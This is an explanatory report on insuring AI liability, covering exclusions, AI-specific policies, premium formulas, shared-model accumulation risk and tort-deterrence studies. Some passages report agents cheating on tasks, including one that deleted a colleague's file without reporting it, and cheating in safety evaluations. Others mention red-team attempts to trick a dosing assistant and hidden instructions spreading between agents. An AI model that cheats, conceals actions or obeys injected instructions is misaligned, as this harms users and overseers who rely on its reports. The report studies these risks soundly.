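In 2025, the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an AI exclusion for directors' and officers' insurance, errors and omissions insurance, and fiduciary liability insurance (which covers people who manage benefit plans). The exclusion applies to AI of any kind. According to Carrier Management, it excludes claims over harm done by an AI system, as well as claims about a company's AI policies and procedures, any legal duty connected with its use of AI, and its failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

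A company can therefore lose cover without using AI at all. If a criminal used AI to forge a prescription and a pharmacist failed to spot the forgery, an insurer whose errors and omissions policy included this clause could refuse the claim. The pharmacy could do little to reduce that risk by choosing its own software carefully.

The clauses would affect three claims from the pharmacy example as follows:

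| Claim | CG 40 47 | CG 40 48 | CG 35 08 | Berkley's clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor sues the pharmacy over the chatbot's false statement | Removes the general liability cover | Removes the general liability cover | No effect | Removes any cover under an errors and omissions policy |
| The tacrolimus patient sues the vendor | Removes the general liability cover | No effect | Removes the cover if the vendor has a separate products policy | Removes any cover under an errors and omissions policy |
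| Shareholders sue the vendor's executives for hiding the dosing problem | No effect | No effect | No effect | Removes the directors' and officers' cover |

None of these endorsements changes the pharmacist's own malpractice policy, which would still pay the pharmacist's share of the damages from the overdose unless its insurer also added an exclusion.

Policyholders can contest an exclusion in court. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* notes that courts generally read exclusions narrowly, and that an insurer may have to defend a whole lawsuit if only some of its allegations involve AI. The tacrolimus patient might allege both that the assistant misread the prescription and that the vendor never trained the pharmacy's staff. The vendor's insurer might have to pay to defend the vendor against both claims, even if it owed no damages for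 the first. But Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Carrier Management, says no leading case has yet shown how courts will read the AI clauses.

### From a filing to a customer's policy

Insurers began filing the ISO forms with state regulators in August 2025. By July 31, 2026, Trades Coverage had counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia. Of these, 2,369 (58%) were already in force. Filings peaked at 413 in February 2026. All but 123 records concerned types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy.

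The count shows how quickly insurers prepared to exclude AI, but not how many insurers did so, because one that files the same clause in forty states can produce forty records. When a record is "in force", the insurer may use the clause in that state, but it can leave the clause out of any customer's policy because the forms are optional. The count also misses surplus lines insurers, which specialize in unusual risks, because they generally do not have to file their wording.

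State insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies, according to an April 23, 2026 report by The Information, a technology news site, cited by CSIS. This figure is a share of requests, so it also does not measure how many customers have lost cover.

There is less evidence from actual policies. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, a broker's note to clients, says that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on general liability policies. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have gone from discussing exclusions to implementing them. But Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the forms, told Carrier Management that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Most business policies last a year, so many customers would first see the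 clause when they renewed in 2026.

McMullin expects insurers to adopt AI exclusions rapidly, but she also points out that a policy with a broad exclusion is harder to sell when nearly every business uses AI, and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk. Lam defends exclusions, arguing that without them an underwriter might refuse to insure the customer at all. The pharmacy is better off with a policy that excludes its chatbot but covers claims from customers who slip on a wet floor than with no policy.

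So far, the ISO forms mostly exclude losses that few people have sued over. A Gallagher study, also described by Carrier Management, found that AI-related lawsuits in the United States rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases, copyright claims 11.2%, and claims over privacy and similar personal rights 10.2%. General liability policies usually exclude patent claims already. McMullin therefore expects the first disputes over AI exclusions to involve directors' and officers' policies and errors and omissions policies, where Berkley's clause applies. Testudo, which supplied the study's figures, sells AI insurance, and Gallagher is a broker, so both gain if businesses worry about being sued.

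### Insurance that names AI

A few insurers sell affirmative cover, and their payment triggers differ widely. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Its specialists examine the system and its test results before offering terms. The buyer and Munich Re agree in advance on a performance measure and a minimum level, and Munich Re pays if the system falls below that level.

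Suppose the pharmacy's vendor guarantees that its assistant will suggest the wrong strength no more than once in 10,000 prescriptions. If the rate rises to five in 10,000, performance insurance could refund the vendor's customers. But if the rate stays at one in 10,000 and that one error poisons the tacrolimus patient, the insurance pays nothing, because the error rate is within the guarantee. The insurance therefore gives the vendor a strong reason to monitor its error rate, but much less reason to care which errors are dangerous.

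Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering AI liability insurance in 2025 with backing from insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. The insurance pays legal costs and damages when someone sues over an AI system that has performed worse than expected, based on Armilla's assessment beforehand. A chatbot that gave correct answers 95% of the time when Armilla tested it and later slipped to 85% could qualify. On those terms, Air Canada could have claimed for its chatbot's wrong answer to Jake Moffatt about bereavement fares only if the chatbot had become less accurate overall.

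The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, links insurance to certification. It publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers areas including security, safety, reliability and data handling. To be certified, a company needs an outside audit of its safeguards and repeated technical tests that try to make its agent misbehave. AIUC has advertised cover of up to $50 million. This arrangement comes closest to the economic models, in which the insurer can see whether the safeguard is in place. However, AIUC writes the standard and also profits when companies seek certification, so it has some reason to keep the standard easy to meet. It would have more reason to be strict if it paid most of the claims itself.

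Testudo insures businesses that use generative AI and tracks lawsuits to estimate the claims those businesses are likely to face. HSB, part of Munich Re, has announced AI liability cover for small businesses. HSB's policy would be the natural replacement for the cover that CG 40 47 removes, but Rosanes reported in August 2026 that Trades Coverage had found no "admitted" replacement, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer that has filed its terms. Trades Coverage would earn commission on such a product, so it has a reason to draw attention to the gap.

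Insurers usually negotiate the price of AI cover with each buyer and seldom publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether a vendor with a dose check pays less than one without it. All these sellers say their tests make AI safer, which may be true, but none yet has many years of claims to compare with its test results.

### What the frontier developers have

A $50 million policy would make little difference to the largest AI developers. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* (Criddle and Harris, 2025), a *Financial Times* article from October 2025, is the best public evidence about their insurance. It is the source of the report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025) reports that another person familiar with the policy put the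 figure significantly lower. Everyone the *Financial Times* spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the claims OpenAI might face.

The broker Aon arranged OpenAI's insurance. Its head of cyber risk, Kevin Kalinich, said insurers lacked "enough capacity" for companies that provide AI models. He was also concerned about accumulation risk.

OpenAI has considered insuring itself by setting aside money from investors, possibly in a captive, which is an insurance company owned by its policyholder. A captive would keep some money available to pay for an accident. But OpenAI would be paying premiums to itself, so it would bear the whole loss unless the captive bought reinsurance. Bearing the whole loss avoids moral hazard, but it leaves no outside insurer to inspect OpenAI's models or threaten to raise its premium.

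Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that Anthropic has also considered using investors' money for legal claims. Anthropic is paying part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement itself, though the explainer site EconoFact says the exact share is unclear.

Anthropic's prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, warns investors about uninsurable catastrophes. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes its statement that current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage." According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the filing also warns that insurers may lack expertise as well as capacity. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents because shareholders can sue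 over one they left out. Still, the warning agrees with what Kalinich told the *Financial Times* a year earlier.

Sellers reports that Anthropic has also promised some uncapped indemnities. These could move large losses from customers to Anthropic, which is best able to correct its model. But they would not help the pharmacy if, like most developers' indemnities, they cover only intellectual property claims.

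Thin insurance does less to weaken Anthropic's incentives than it would for a company with little cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. The copyright settlement was about 1% of that, so the company is far from judgment-proof for any claim that has yet reached a court, although much of its cash is already committed to roughly $800 billion of spending on computing power. Without insurance, Anthropic would have at least as much reason to avoid a $1 billion loss as it would with insurance, but neither its insurance nor its cash would come close to covering a loss of $500 billion.

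### Does an exclusion make anyone safer?

Gallagher warns that a builder whose policy includes the CG 40 47 exclusion may break a contract that requires full liability insurance, or fail to qualify to bid for work. CSIS argues more broadly that insurers are regulating AI by withdrawing from it, and that businesses often can't, in practice, do what they can't insure. This argument fits small businesses better than it fits OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both kept growing with insurance widely considered inadequate.

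An exclusion's effect on safety depends on how much the policyholder can afford to lose. In the pharmacy example, the insured vendor paid only its $50,000 deductible toward its $300,000 share of the settlement. With an exclusion, it would pay the full $300,000, which would make the $30,000 dose check look like a much better investment.

If a court instead orders the vendor to pay $3 million, the vendor loses its $400,000 in assets with or without the exclusion. The exclusion then costs the patient the $1 million the insurer would have paid and gives the vendor no additional reason to prevent the injury.

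An exclusion can also leave the loss with the company less able to prevent it. Suppose the pharmacy's insurer excludes defamation by the chatbot. The pharmacy can remove or replace the chatbot, but it cannot retrain the model, and its contract with the vendor probably limits what it can recover to a year's fees. The vendor could have prevented the false statement, but it would probably lose no more than those fees and a customer. An exclusion in the vendor's policy would do more for safety, provided that the doctor sued the vendor and the vendor had money to pay damages.

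An AI exclusion applies equally to careful and careless uses of AI, so a builder who checks every AI estimate loses the same cover as one who checks none. A builder with plenty of assets would still want to check, to avoid the uninsured loss. But the easiest way to keep the cover is not to use AI, even where it would have made the work safer. The next easiest is to keep no record of using it, because an insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies, and a builder with no record may still get paid.

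Exclusions also remove an insurer's reason to fund safety measures that help many customers but that no single customer would pay for. The Institute for Law & AI illustrates this with fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbors. The owner has little reason to consider that benefit, but a company that insures the whole street saves money on every house. Suppose 100 pharmacies use the same dosing assistant, and each expects to lose $2,000 a year to its errors. A thorough test that would prevent those losses costs $50,000, so no single pharmacy would pay for it. An insurer that covered 60 of the pharmacies would save $120,000 a year in claims, more than the price of the test, but it would save nothing if its policies excluded AI.

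Insurers could still recover that benefit by excluding AI from ordinary policies and selling the cover separately, with testing as a condition. The vendor would then see a price for its AI risk, which is hidden under silent cover. Insurers did something similar with cyber risk, but Rosanes notes that businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO dealt with cyber losses in its general liability forms. The AI exclusions arrived before most small businesses could replace the lost cover. Even when replacement cover is available, a vendor with only $400,000 to lose may go without it, as Shavell's model predicts, unless its customers refuse to buy from an uninsured company.

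## How insurers can estimate and price AI risk

For most kinds of insurance, insurers base prices on past claims. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 pharmacies and pays 50 dosing claims a year, at an average of $70,000 each. That comes to $3.5 million, or $350 per pharmacy, to which the insurer adds its expenses and profit. It can charge more to groups with more past claims, such as pharmacies that fill more prescriptions. Actuaries, the statisticians who do this work, depend on next year's claims resembling last year's.

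### Why past claims are a poor guide to AI

An insurer that received 50 claims last year can estimate its long-run average fairly well. The average probably lies between 37 and 66 claims a year (a 95% confidence interval). But if it received only two AI claims, the same interval runs from 0.24 to 7.2 a year, so its highest plausible premium is about thirty times its lowest.

More years of data would normally narrow that range, but AI changes too fast for this to help much. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling about every four months.

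The same model may summarize documents for one customer and move money for another. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) simulated 25,000 agent tasks to see how much this matters. A single price for everyone who used the product differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for a price based on the customer, the task and a record of the agent's actions. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid and left, and the price rose for those who stayed.

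The simulation generated losses with rules that used the same information as the detailed price, so the improvement would probably be much smaller with real claims. Still, the researchers make a reasonable case that an insurer can price an agent only if it has a defined role, limited permissions and a history of comparable tasks. The pharmacy's dosing assistant would meet these conditions, but an assistant that can read email, spend money and write software for anyone would not.

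### A formula for the premium

Trout and colleagues propose this formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of a claim, probability is the chance of a claim each time someone uses the AI, and exposure is the amount of use. Multiplying the three gives the expected cost of claims. The next three terms adjust that cost for the system's design and safeguards, the industry that uses it, and the chance that one cause will produce many claims at once.

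The formula comes without values, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose the vendor's assistant handles 2 million conversations a year, one in a million leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $40,000.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | 2 million × 1 per million × $40,000 | $80,000 |
| System: the vendor has a dose check | × 0.85 | $68,000 |
| Sector: health care | × 1.25 | $85,000 |
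| Accumulation: many insured vendors use the same model | × 1.3 | $110,500 |
| Profit margin of 15% | ÷ 0.85 | $130,000 |

An error in any term in the numerator changes the premium in proportion. If the true rate is three claims per million, the premium should be $390,000. An insurer that charged $130,000 would collect about half of the $255,000 in claims it should expect to pay. Errors also compound, so an insurer that overestimated severity, probability and exposure by 50% each would charge more than three times the correct premium.

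An insurer can also easily count a safeguard twice. If it measured the claim rate with the dose check switched on, applying the factor of 0.85 would credit the vendor for the same check again. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests a different basis for the system factor, tying premiums to how independently an AI can act. This might encourage vendors to build less autonomous products, but insurers would first need evidence that autonomy, measured this way, leads to more claims.

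The formula has no term for the insurer's expenses, so the "profit margin" has to cover them. If commissions and administration take 30% of the premium and the insurer wants a 15% profit, it has to divide by 0.55, which raises the premium to about $201,000.

The formula also leaves out deductibles and limits, and the average claim isn't enough to work out their effect. Suppose nine claims in ten cost $10,000 and the tenth costs $310,000, for an average of $40,000. With a $50,000 deductible, the insurer pays nothing on the nine small claims and $260,000 on the large one, an average of $26,000 per claim. Adding a $200,000 limit on each payment would reduce that average to $20,000. If every claim cost $40,000 instead, the average claim would be the same, but the insurer would pay nothing.

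Xu and colleagues apply the deductible and limit to each possible loss before averaging. They also add a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, because an insurer has to keep capital available for bad years. In their simulation, a heavy charge of this kind drove some customers away but raised the chance that premiums would cover claims and administrative costs from 4.5% to 79.8%.

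### Estimating what a claim will cost

An insurer can base much of its severity estimate on older kinds of claims. A wrong dose does the same damage whether a person or a program suggested it, so a sensible starting point is the average of $72,972 that CNA and HPSO's pharmacist insurer paid per wrong-dose claim. Using that figure instead of $40,000 would raise the vendor's premium to about $237,000. Trout and colleagues recommend the same approach for data breaches, defamation and bad financial advice.

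Records of AI incidents are less useful for this purpose because public databases rarely include exact costs. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, for example, lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. It scores each case by how far the agent went beyond its task and how much it concealed, but not by financial loss.

Insurers can also hire people to attack the system, which is known as adversarial testing or red teaming. Testers might try to trick the dosing assistant into approving forged opioid prescriptions or revealing patients' records. If they succeed, the insurer knows that a severe loss is possible. Trout and colleagues think the tests can also put an upper bound on severity, but this seems too optimistic because a more skillful attacker might succeed where the testers failed.

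### Estimating how often claims will happen

Performance evaluations measure how often an agent fails in ordinary use. The insurer might give the assistant thousands of realistic prescriptions and count the wrong doses. But directly measuring a rate as low as one claim per million is impractical, because the insurer would need about 3 million test conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million.

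The insurer therefore has to measure a more common error and estimate how many of those errors become claims. Suppose the assistant suggests a wrong dose once in 10,000 conversations, pharmacists catch 98% of the mistakes, and half of the patients who receive a wrong dose make a claim. That gives one claim per million conversations. The test measures only the assistant's error rate, so the insurer has to estimate the other two figures. If pharmacists catch 94% of the mistakes instead, there will be three claims per million conversations, and the premium should be $390,000.

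The insurer also can't rely on general trends. AIUC, Trout's employer, built an index from several public sources and estimated that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. But Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the index mixes lawsuits with banned accounts and blocked content, and that businesses often don't disclose their AI failures. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more costly. An insurer that cut its premiums by 80% on this evidence would run a large risk of charging too little.

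Insurers can measure exposure more easily if the vendor shares its records. They usually estimate it from a company's revenue or number of employees, but neither shows how much the company uses AI. Trout and colleagues want insurers to obtain usage records from the model's provider, much as some car insurers collect driving data. The provider could also tell them which version of the model the vendor runs and whether its content filter is on. Without such records, the assistant's use could grow from 2 million to 6 million conversations after the policy began without the insurer knowing, and the premium would be a third of what it should be.

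### Questionnaires, audits and AIUC-1

Underwriters, who decide whom an insurer will cover and on what terms, also ask how a company manages its AI, including where the data came from, whether the company keeps good records, and whether a person can override the AI, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* (2026). One underwriter told the magazine that human oversight is a "massive benefit" in areas such as medicine and lending. But Michael von Gablenz, who heads Munich Re's AI insurance team, said that adding questions to a form is not enough.

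Applicants can misunderstand a question or lie, so an insurer may want an auditor to check the answers against a published standard. Trout and colleagues compare AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, with three alternatives. To limit invented answers, AIUC-1 requires agents to have safeguards, such as filters that check whether a source supports an answer, and to pass outside tests. The NIST framework only recommends such measures, and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not mention invented answers. AIUC updates its standard and requires new tests every quarter, whereas ISO and NIST take years between revisions.

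Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work for AIUC. Their co-authors reviewed the comparison for fairness but did not endorse AIUC-1. The more specific requirements should make an audit more useful to an underwriter, but nobody has shown that certified companies have fewer claims.

Certification can't replace underwriting either. An agent that trades shares and an agent that summarizes documents could both meet the AIUC-1 standard, but the trading agent could lose far more money. AIUC-1 also has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying model or the cloud computing. A healthcare vendor could follow every requirement and still harm patients because its model provider released a faulty update.

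### Whether test scores predict claims

Joerg Proeve, a former insurance executive who now advises insurers, has seen no public demonstration that insurers can turn an AI test score into a price. He argues in *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* (Insurance Thought Leadership) that insurers would have to show that the score predicts the frequency and cost of losses. An agent's rate of invented answers can change with the questions, the tester, the version of the model and the business that uses it. He quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded in June 2026 that current evaluation methods "are not fit for that purpose."

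In a partial test, Xu and colleagues scored 5,000 real runs of coding agents by how risky the agents' actions were and checked whether the score could identify failures. The score would rate a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is a weak signal, and the test measured failed coding tasks, not insurance claims. The researchers warn that the relationship between the risk score and failure can differ in customer service, where an agent may fail by doing too little.

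Some tests find very large differences between models. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using and did not report it.

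An insurer could not use these figures as claim rates in the formula, because most cheating does not lead to a claim. If every instance did, even GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.8%, would produce 16,000 claims a year from the vendor's 2 million conversations, and the premium would be about $1 billion. The deleted file might cost nothing if the team had a copy, or a great deal if it did not. Agents also cause losses without cheating, for example by misreading a decimal point.

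The ranking of models by cheating rate might still be useful. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the argument that such cheating is a warning about more important work. That is plausible, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating rate was 78 times GPT-6.2 Astra's, and insurers have no basis yet for deciding whether the premium for Gemini 3.8 Flash should be 78 times as high, twice as high or the same.

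Cheating can also make the tests less reliable. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports finding it in every one of its capability evaluations. A dosing assistant that found the answers to its test could get an excellent score and still poison patients. Separately, Proeve argues that results from Armilla and AIUC cannot be independent because both companies also sell insurance for the systems they test.

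An insurer with enough customers could find out fairly quickly whether scores predict claims. Suppose it covers 100 vendors that average two claims a year each, and the true claim rate is twice as high in the half with worse scores. It would expect about 133 claims a year from the worse half and 67 from the better half, a gap too large to be due to chance. With ten vendors, it would expect about 13 and 7, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the example, 100 vendors would pay $13 million a year in premiums. Proeve describes the total premium for dedicated AI liability insurance as "immaterial," so the obstacle for now may simply be a lack of customers.

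### When many customers depend on one model

Accumulation risk can make two portfolios very different even if their expected losses are the same. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 vendors, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in any year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. In one version, the vendors' failures are independent. In the other, all the vendors use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a fault in it costs every vendor $1 million.

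| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of a year without claims | Almost zero | 99% |
| Chance of claims above $20 million | Less than 0.2% | 1% |
| Claims in a 1-in-100 bad year | About $18 million | $1 billion |

If the insurer collects $15 million a year in premiums, it will usually make a profit on either portfolio. With the shared model, it has an 82% chance of going twenty years without a claim, so it may see no claims until the year it goes bankrupt. Past claims therefore give almost no warning of this risk.

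Selling more policies does not remove the risk of a shared failure. When failures are independent, the average loss per vendor typically varies by about $3,150 a year in a portfolio of 1,000 vendors, and by only $315 in one of 100,000. Xu and colleagues show that the variation never disappears if a shared failure is possible. As the portfolio grows, the variance of the average loss approaches q(1 − q)(S − I)², where q is the chance of a shared failure, S is the average loss per vendor when it happens, and I is the average loss when it does not. If there is a 1% chance of a shared failure that costs each vendor $1 million, and there are no other losses, the typical variation remains about $99,500 per vendor however many vendors the insurer covers.

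The factor of 1.3 in the vendor's premium would be much too low for such a portfolio. The insurer would need about $1 billion in capital to survive the shared failure. If investors wanted an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, premiums would have to cover $80 million for them as well as $10 million in expected claims. The accumulation factor would have to be about 9, which would raise the vendor's premium from $130,000 to $900,000. Insurers can reduce this cost by covering customers that use different models or by buying reinsurance, but many reinsurers will be exposed to the same few models.

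Trout and colleagues say that more than 80% of AI deployments depend on three providers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Elsewhere they describe the same figure, from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, as the three companies' share of the market for selling businesses access to models. The figure is not a direct count of deployments, and it does not mean that 80% of them would fail together. Each provider offers several models, and many vendors can switch to another provider during an outage. But a backup helps only if someone notices the failure, and a model that suggests wrong doses would still appear to be working.

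Accumulation risk has other sources. Three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. An attacker could write text with hidden instructions that spread from one agent to the next, though so far only researchers have demonstrated such attacks. Agents from different companies could also react to one another, as trading programs do in a sudden market crash. Changes in the law could also create accumulation risk. If an appeals court ruled that AI software was a product, every vendor in that state could face more claims at once, even if no model had changed.

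For now, insurers mostly limit this risk by selling small policies and excluding large failures at the companies that supply the models. Broader exclusions could remove cover for much of what a vendor wants to insure. The vendor might have no cover for the tacrolimus overdose if the underlying model misread a decimal point, but the insurer would pay if the vendor's own software caused the mistake. Trout and colleagues point out that without detailed records, an insurer often cannot tell these cases apart, so the two sides may argue over the cause.

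### When a premium changes conduct

A discount gives the vendor a financial reason to adopt a safeguard only if it saves more than the safeguard costs. The vendor's premium would be about $153,000 without the dose check, so the 15% discount saves it about $23,000 a year. That would repay a one-time cost of $30,000 within two years. If the check costs $30,000 every year, for example because the vendor has to employ reviewers, the discount would have to be about 20%. A slightly smaller discount might be enough if the check also reduced the deductibles the vendor pays or helped it keep customers.

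Insurers in other industries have offered discounts of this size. Trout and colleagues report premium differences of up to about 40% for nuclear plants with good safety reports, and discounts of up to 25% for companies with strong cybersecurity. Even a 25% discount would save the vendor about $38,000. But a smaller vendor paying a $20,000 premium would save only $5,000, and its dose check might cost as much to run. Premium discounts are therefore likely to have more effect on large policyholders, unless the safeguard becomes cheaper for small ones.

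The discount can also be too small because premiums, like damages, reflect claims rather than harm. In the example, the dose check reduces the vendor's expected claims by $15,000 a year. If only a fifth of injured patients make a claim, the check prevents $75,000 of harm a year, but the vendor would not spend $50,000 a year on it to get a $23,000 discount.

The insurer also has to know that the vendor has the safeguard in place and keeps using it. A vendor could turn off the dose check after an audit because pharmacists found it annoying. Trout and colleagues propose an audit, time to fix any problems, a second audit, and then tests about every quarter. A vendor that did not fix the problems could face a higher premium or lose its cover.

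Proeve says policyholders fear that an insurer will use their data against them when they make a claim. Insurers also have a reason not to look too closely at a policyholder's AI systems, because an insurer that discovers a weakness and does nothing about it may be liable itself. He proposes an independent body to assess AI systems, similar to a credit rating agency. That could ease both concerns, but an agency whose income came from AI vendors might be reluctant to give them bad scores.

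An insurer can also require a safeguard directly. Xu and colleagues found that more accurate premiums did not reduce the worst losses in their tests, but their simulation did not let customers respond to a discount by becoming more careful, so premiums could only change who paid. When they added a rule that stopped risky actions for review, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72% across 1,000 real coding runs. The rule interrupted 18.8% of the runs, compared with 51.3% for a panel of AI reviewers that gave the same protection. The dollar losses were estimates, but the comparison suggests that an insurer could require review of the riskiest actions without making an agent useless.

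The rule for deciding when to intervene works like the Hand test, with expected claims in place of expected harm. Suppose having a second pharmacist check a prescription costs $5 in time. If an ordinary prescription carries a 1-in-a-million chance of a $40,000 claim, the check prevents at most 4 cents of expected claims. If the assistant has suggested ten times the usual dose and the chance is 1 in 100, the check could prevent up to $400.

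Insurance could also increase harm by encouraging more companies to use AI. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 companies, with a language model making their decisions. When insurance was available, 84.4% of the companies ended up using AI, up from 75.0% without insurance, and the average number of bankruptcies fell from 4.33 to 1.33. The simulation held moral hazard constant, so it did not test whether insured companies became more or less careful. If real companies responded in the same way, and each company using AI caused equal harm, insurers would have to reduce the harm per company by about 11% to keep total harm from rising.

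## Statistical studies of liability in medicine, aviation and road traffic

No study has measured whether liability makes AI companies more careful, because the lawsuits are too recent. Researchers have more evidence from medicine, aviation and road traffic, where legislatures have changed the liability rules many times, often in some states but not others. They can compare accidents before and after a change, and use the unaffected states to estimate what would have happened without it.

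Suppose a state limits malpractice damages, and injuries in its hospitals rise from 100 to 112 per 10,000 patients. In states that changed nothing, they rise from 100 to 104. A researcher using a difference-in-differences comparison would attribute the extra 8 injuries per 10,000 patients to the limit. This is correct only if injuries would otherwise have risen by the same amount in the first state as in the others. A nursing shortage in the first state alone could produce the same figures.

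### Damage caps and hospital injuries

Many states cap noneconomic damages for pain and suffering. Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas adopted such caps between 2003 and 2005. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) examined whether hospitals in those states became less safe afterwards. The study used hospital billing records to count complications that good care can usually prevent, such as accidental cuts during surgery. Some non-fatal complications became more common after the caps.

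According to Engstrom's 2015 review for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new research, an early draft put the increase at 10% to 15% across a broad range of injuries, compared with 26 states that adopted no caps in those years. A 2018 draft estimated that the share of patients with any of these complications rose by 0.16 percentage points, a statistically significant increase. Deaths did not measurably increase. Safety declined gradually, which might explain why studies of only the first years after a cap missed the decline.

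The biggest threat to this conclusion is that all five states changed their law within three years of one another, so some other change in their hospitals or regulations could have caused the increase. Billing records also miss many injuries. The data cover a very large number of patients but only five states that changed their law.

Engstrom explains why the result is surprising. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six valid claims brings no payment, so fewer than 2 injured patients in 100 collect anything. Most doctors have insurance, and their insurers seldom charge them more after a claim. In the earlier example of a developer considering a $2 million safeguard, negligence liability gave the developer no incentive to adopt it once fewer than 40% of victims collected, so by the same reasoning malpractice law should hardly deter anyone.

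Hospitals may have responded to liability even if individual doctors did not. Black, Wagner and Zabinski (2017) found in *The Association between Patient Safety Indicators and Medical Malpractice Risk* that, in Florida and Texas, higher rates of the complications tracked by these indicators were associated with more malpractice claims. A hospital that pays its own claims, or whose insurer looks at its claims, therefore has some financial reason to prevent complications.

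Most other research has found less evidence of deterrence. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, a systematic review of 37 American studies released between 1990 and 2019, concluded that greater liability was generally not associated with better care. Fifteen of the 20 studies of deaths outside childbirth found no evidence of deterrence, nor did any of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays. The review describes Zabinski and Black's 2018 draft as an outlier because 62 of its 93 tests on non-fatal complications outside childbirth pointed to deterrence. The few positive results in other studies could easily be due to chance. One study found an effect in 2 of 23 tests, and chance alone would produce about one significant result.

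Some of the positive results are also hard to believe. One study in the review estimated that doubling a county's malpractice awards per resident would lower its death rate from all causes by 2%. Medical injuries cause only a small fraction of deaths, so the estimate probably reflects other differences between counties with high and low awards.

Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence, including newer studies, and also concluded that caps usually did not harm patients. A hospital association funded the research, and hospitals benefit from caps. But Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledge a weakness in the literature that could affect results in either direction. States adopted their reforms in different years, and the usual statistical methods can mistakenly treat a state that has already changed its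 law as unaffected. Few of the older studies correct for this.

### Why changing damages differs from changing standards

A cap on damages limits what a careless doctor owes without changing what counts as careless. Under negligence, a cap can therefore greatly reduce a patient's compensation without affecting the doctor's conduct. In the earlier example, the developer expected to pay $5 million a year in damages without its $2 million safeguard and nothing with it. If a cap halved the damages to $2.5 million, the developer would still save money by buying the safeguard. A researcher who studied that cap would find no effect on the developer's conduct and could wrongly conclude that liability had no influence on it.

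The developer would buy a $4 million safeguard if the court required it and damages were uncapped. Under the cap, it would rather risk paying $2.5 million in damages. Caps should therefore have the most effect where courts require expensive safeguards.

Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena studied states that had judged doctors by the customary practice of their own area and later switched to a national standard. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Medical Malpractice Laws and Health Care Quality* (2014), health care quality scores rose after the switch, while caps on damages had no visible effect. Courtemanche and Garuccio add that the gains came in areas where care had been worse, with no detectable change in areas with good care.

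That pattern supports the view that the law caused the improvement, since doctors who already met the national standard had nothing to change. It isn't conclusive, because areas with poor care might have caught up anyway as doctors everywhere learned the same methods. The systematic review counts Frakes and Jena among the studies that found no deterrence because of their results for caps and similar reforms. That count leaves out their finding on the national standard, which is the most useful one for AI policy.

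It suggests that future patients in the tacrolimus patient's position might gain more from a ruling that reasonable care requires a dose check than from larger damages. But AI vendors have no equivalent of the national standard that American doctors could adopt, and Choi doubts that the NIST framework could serve as one.

### Births and shared blame

Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, used records of millions of American births from 1989 to 2001 to study two reforms that seem to favor defendants. Cesarean sections and complications of labor became more common after states capped noneconomic damages, but less common after states limited joint and several liability. Joint and several liability, also called the "deep pockets rule," lets a patient collect the full award from any defendant at fault, however small its share of the blame.

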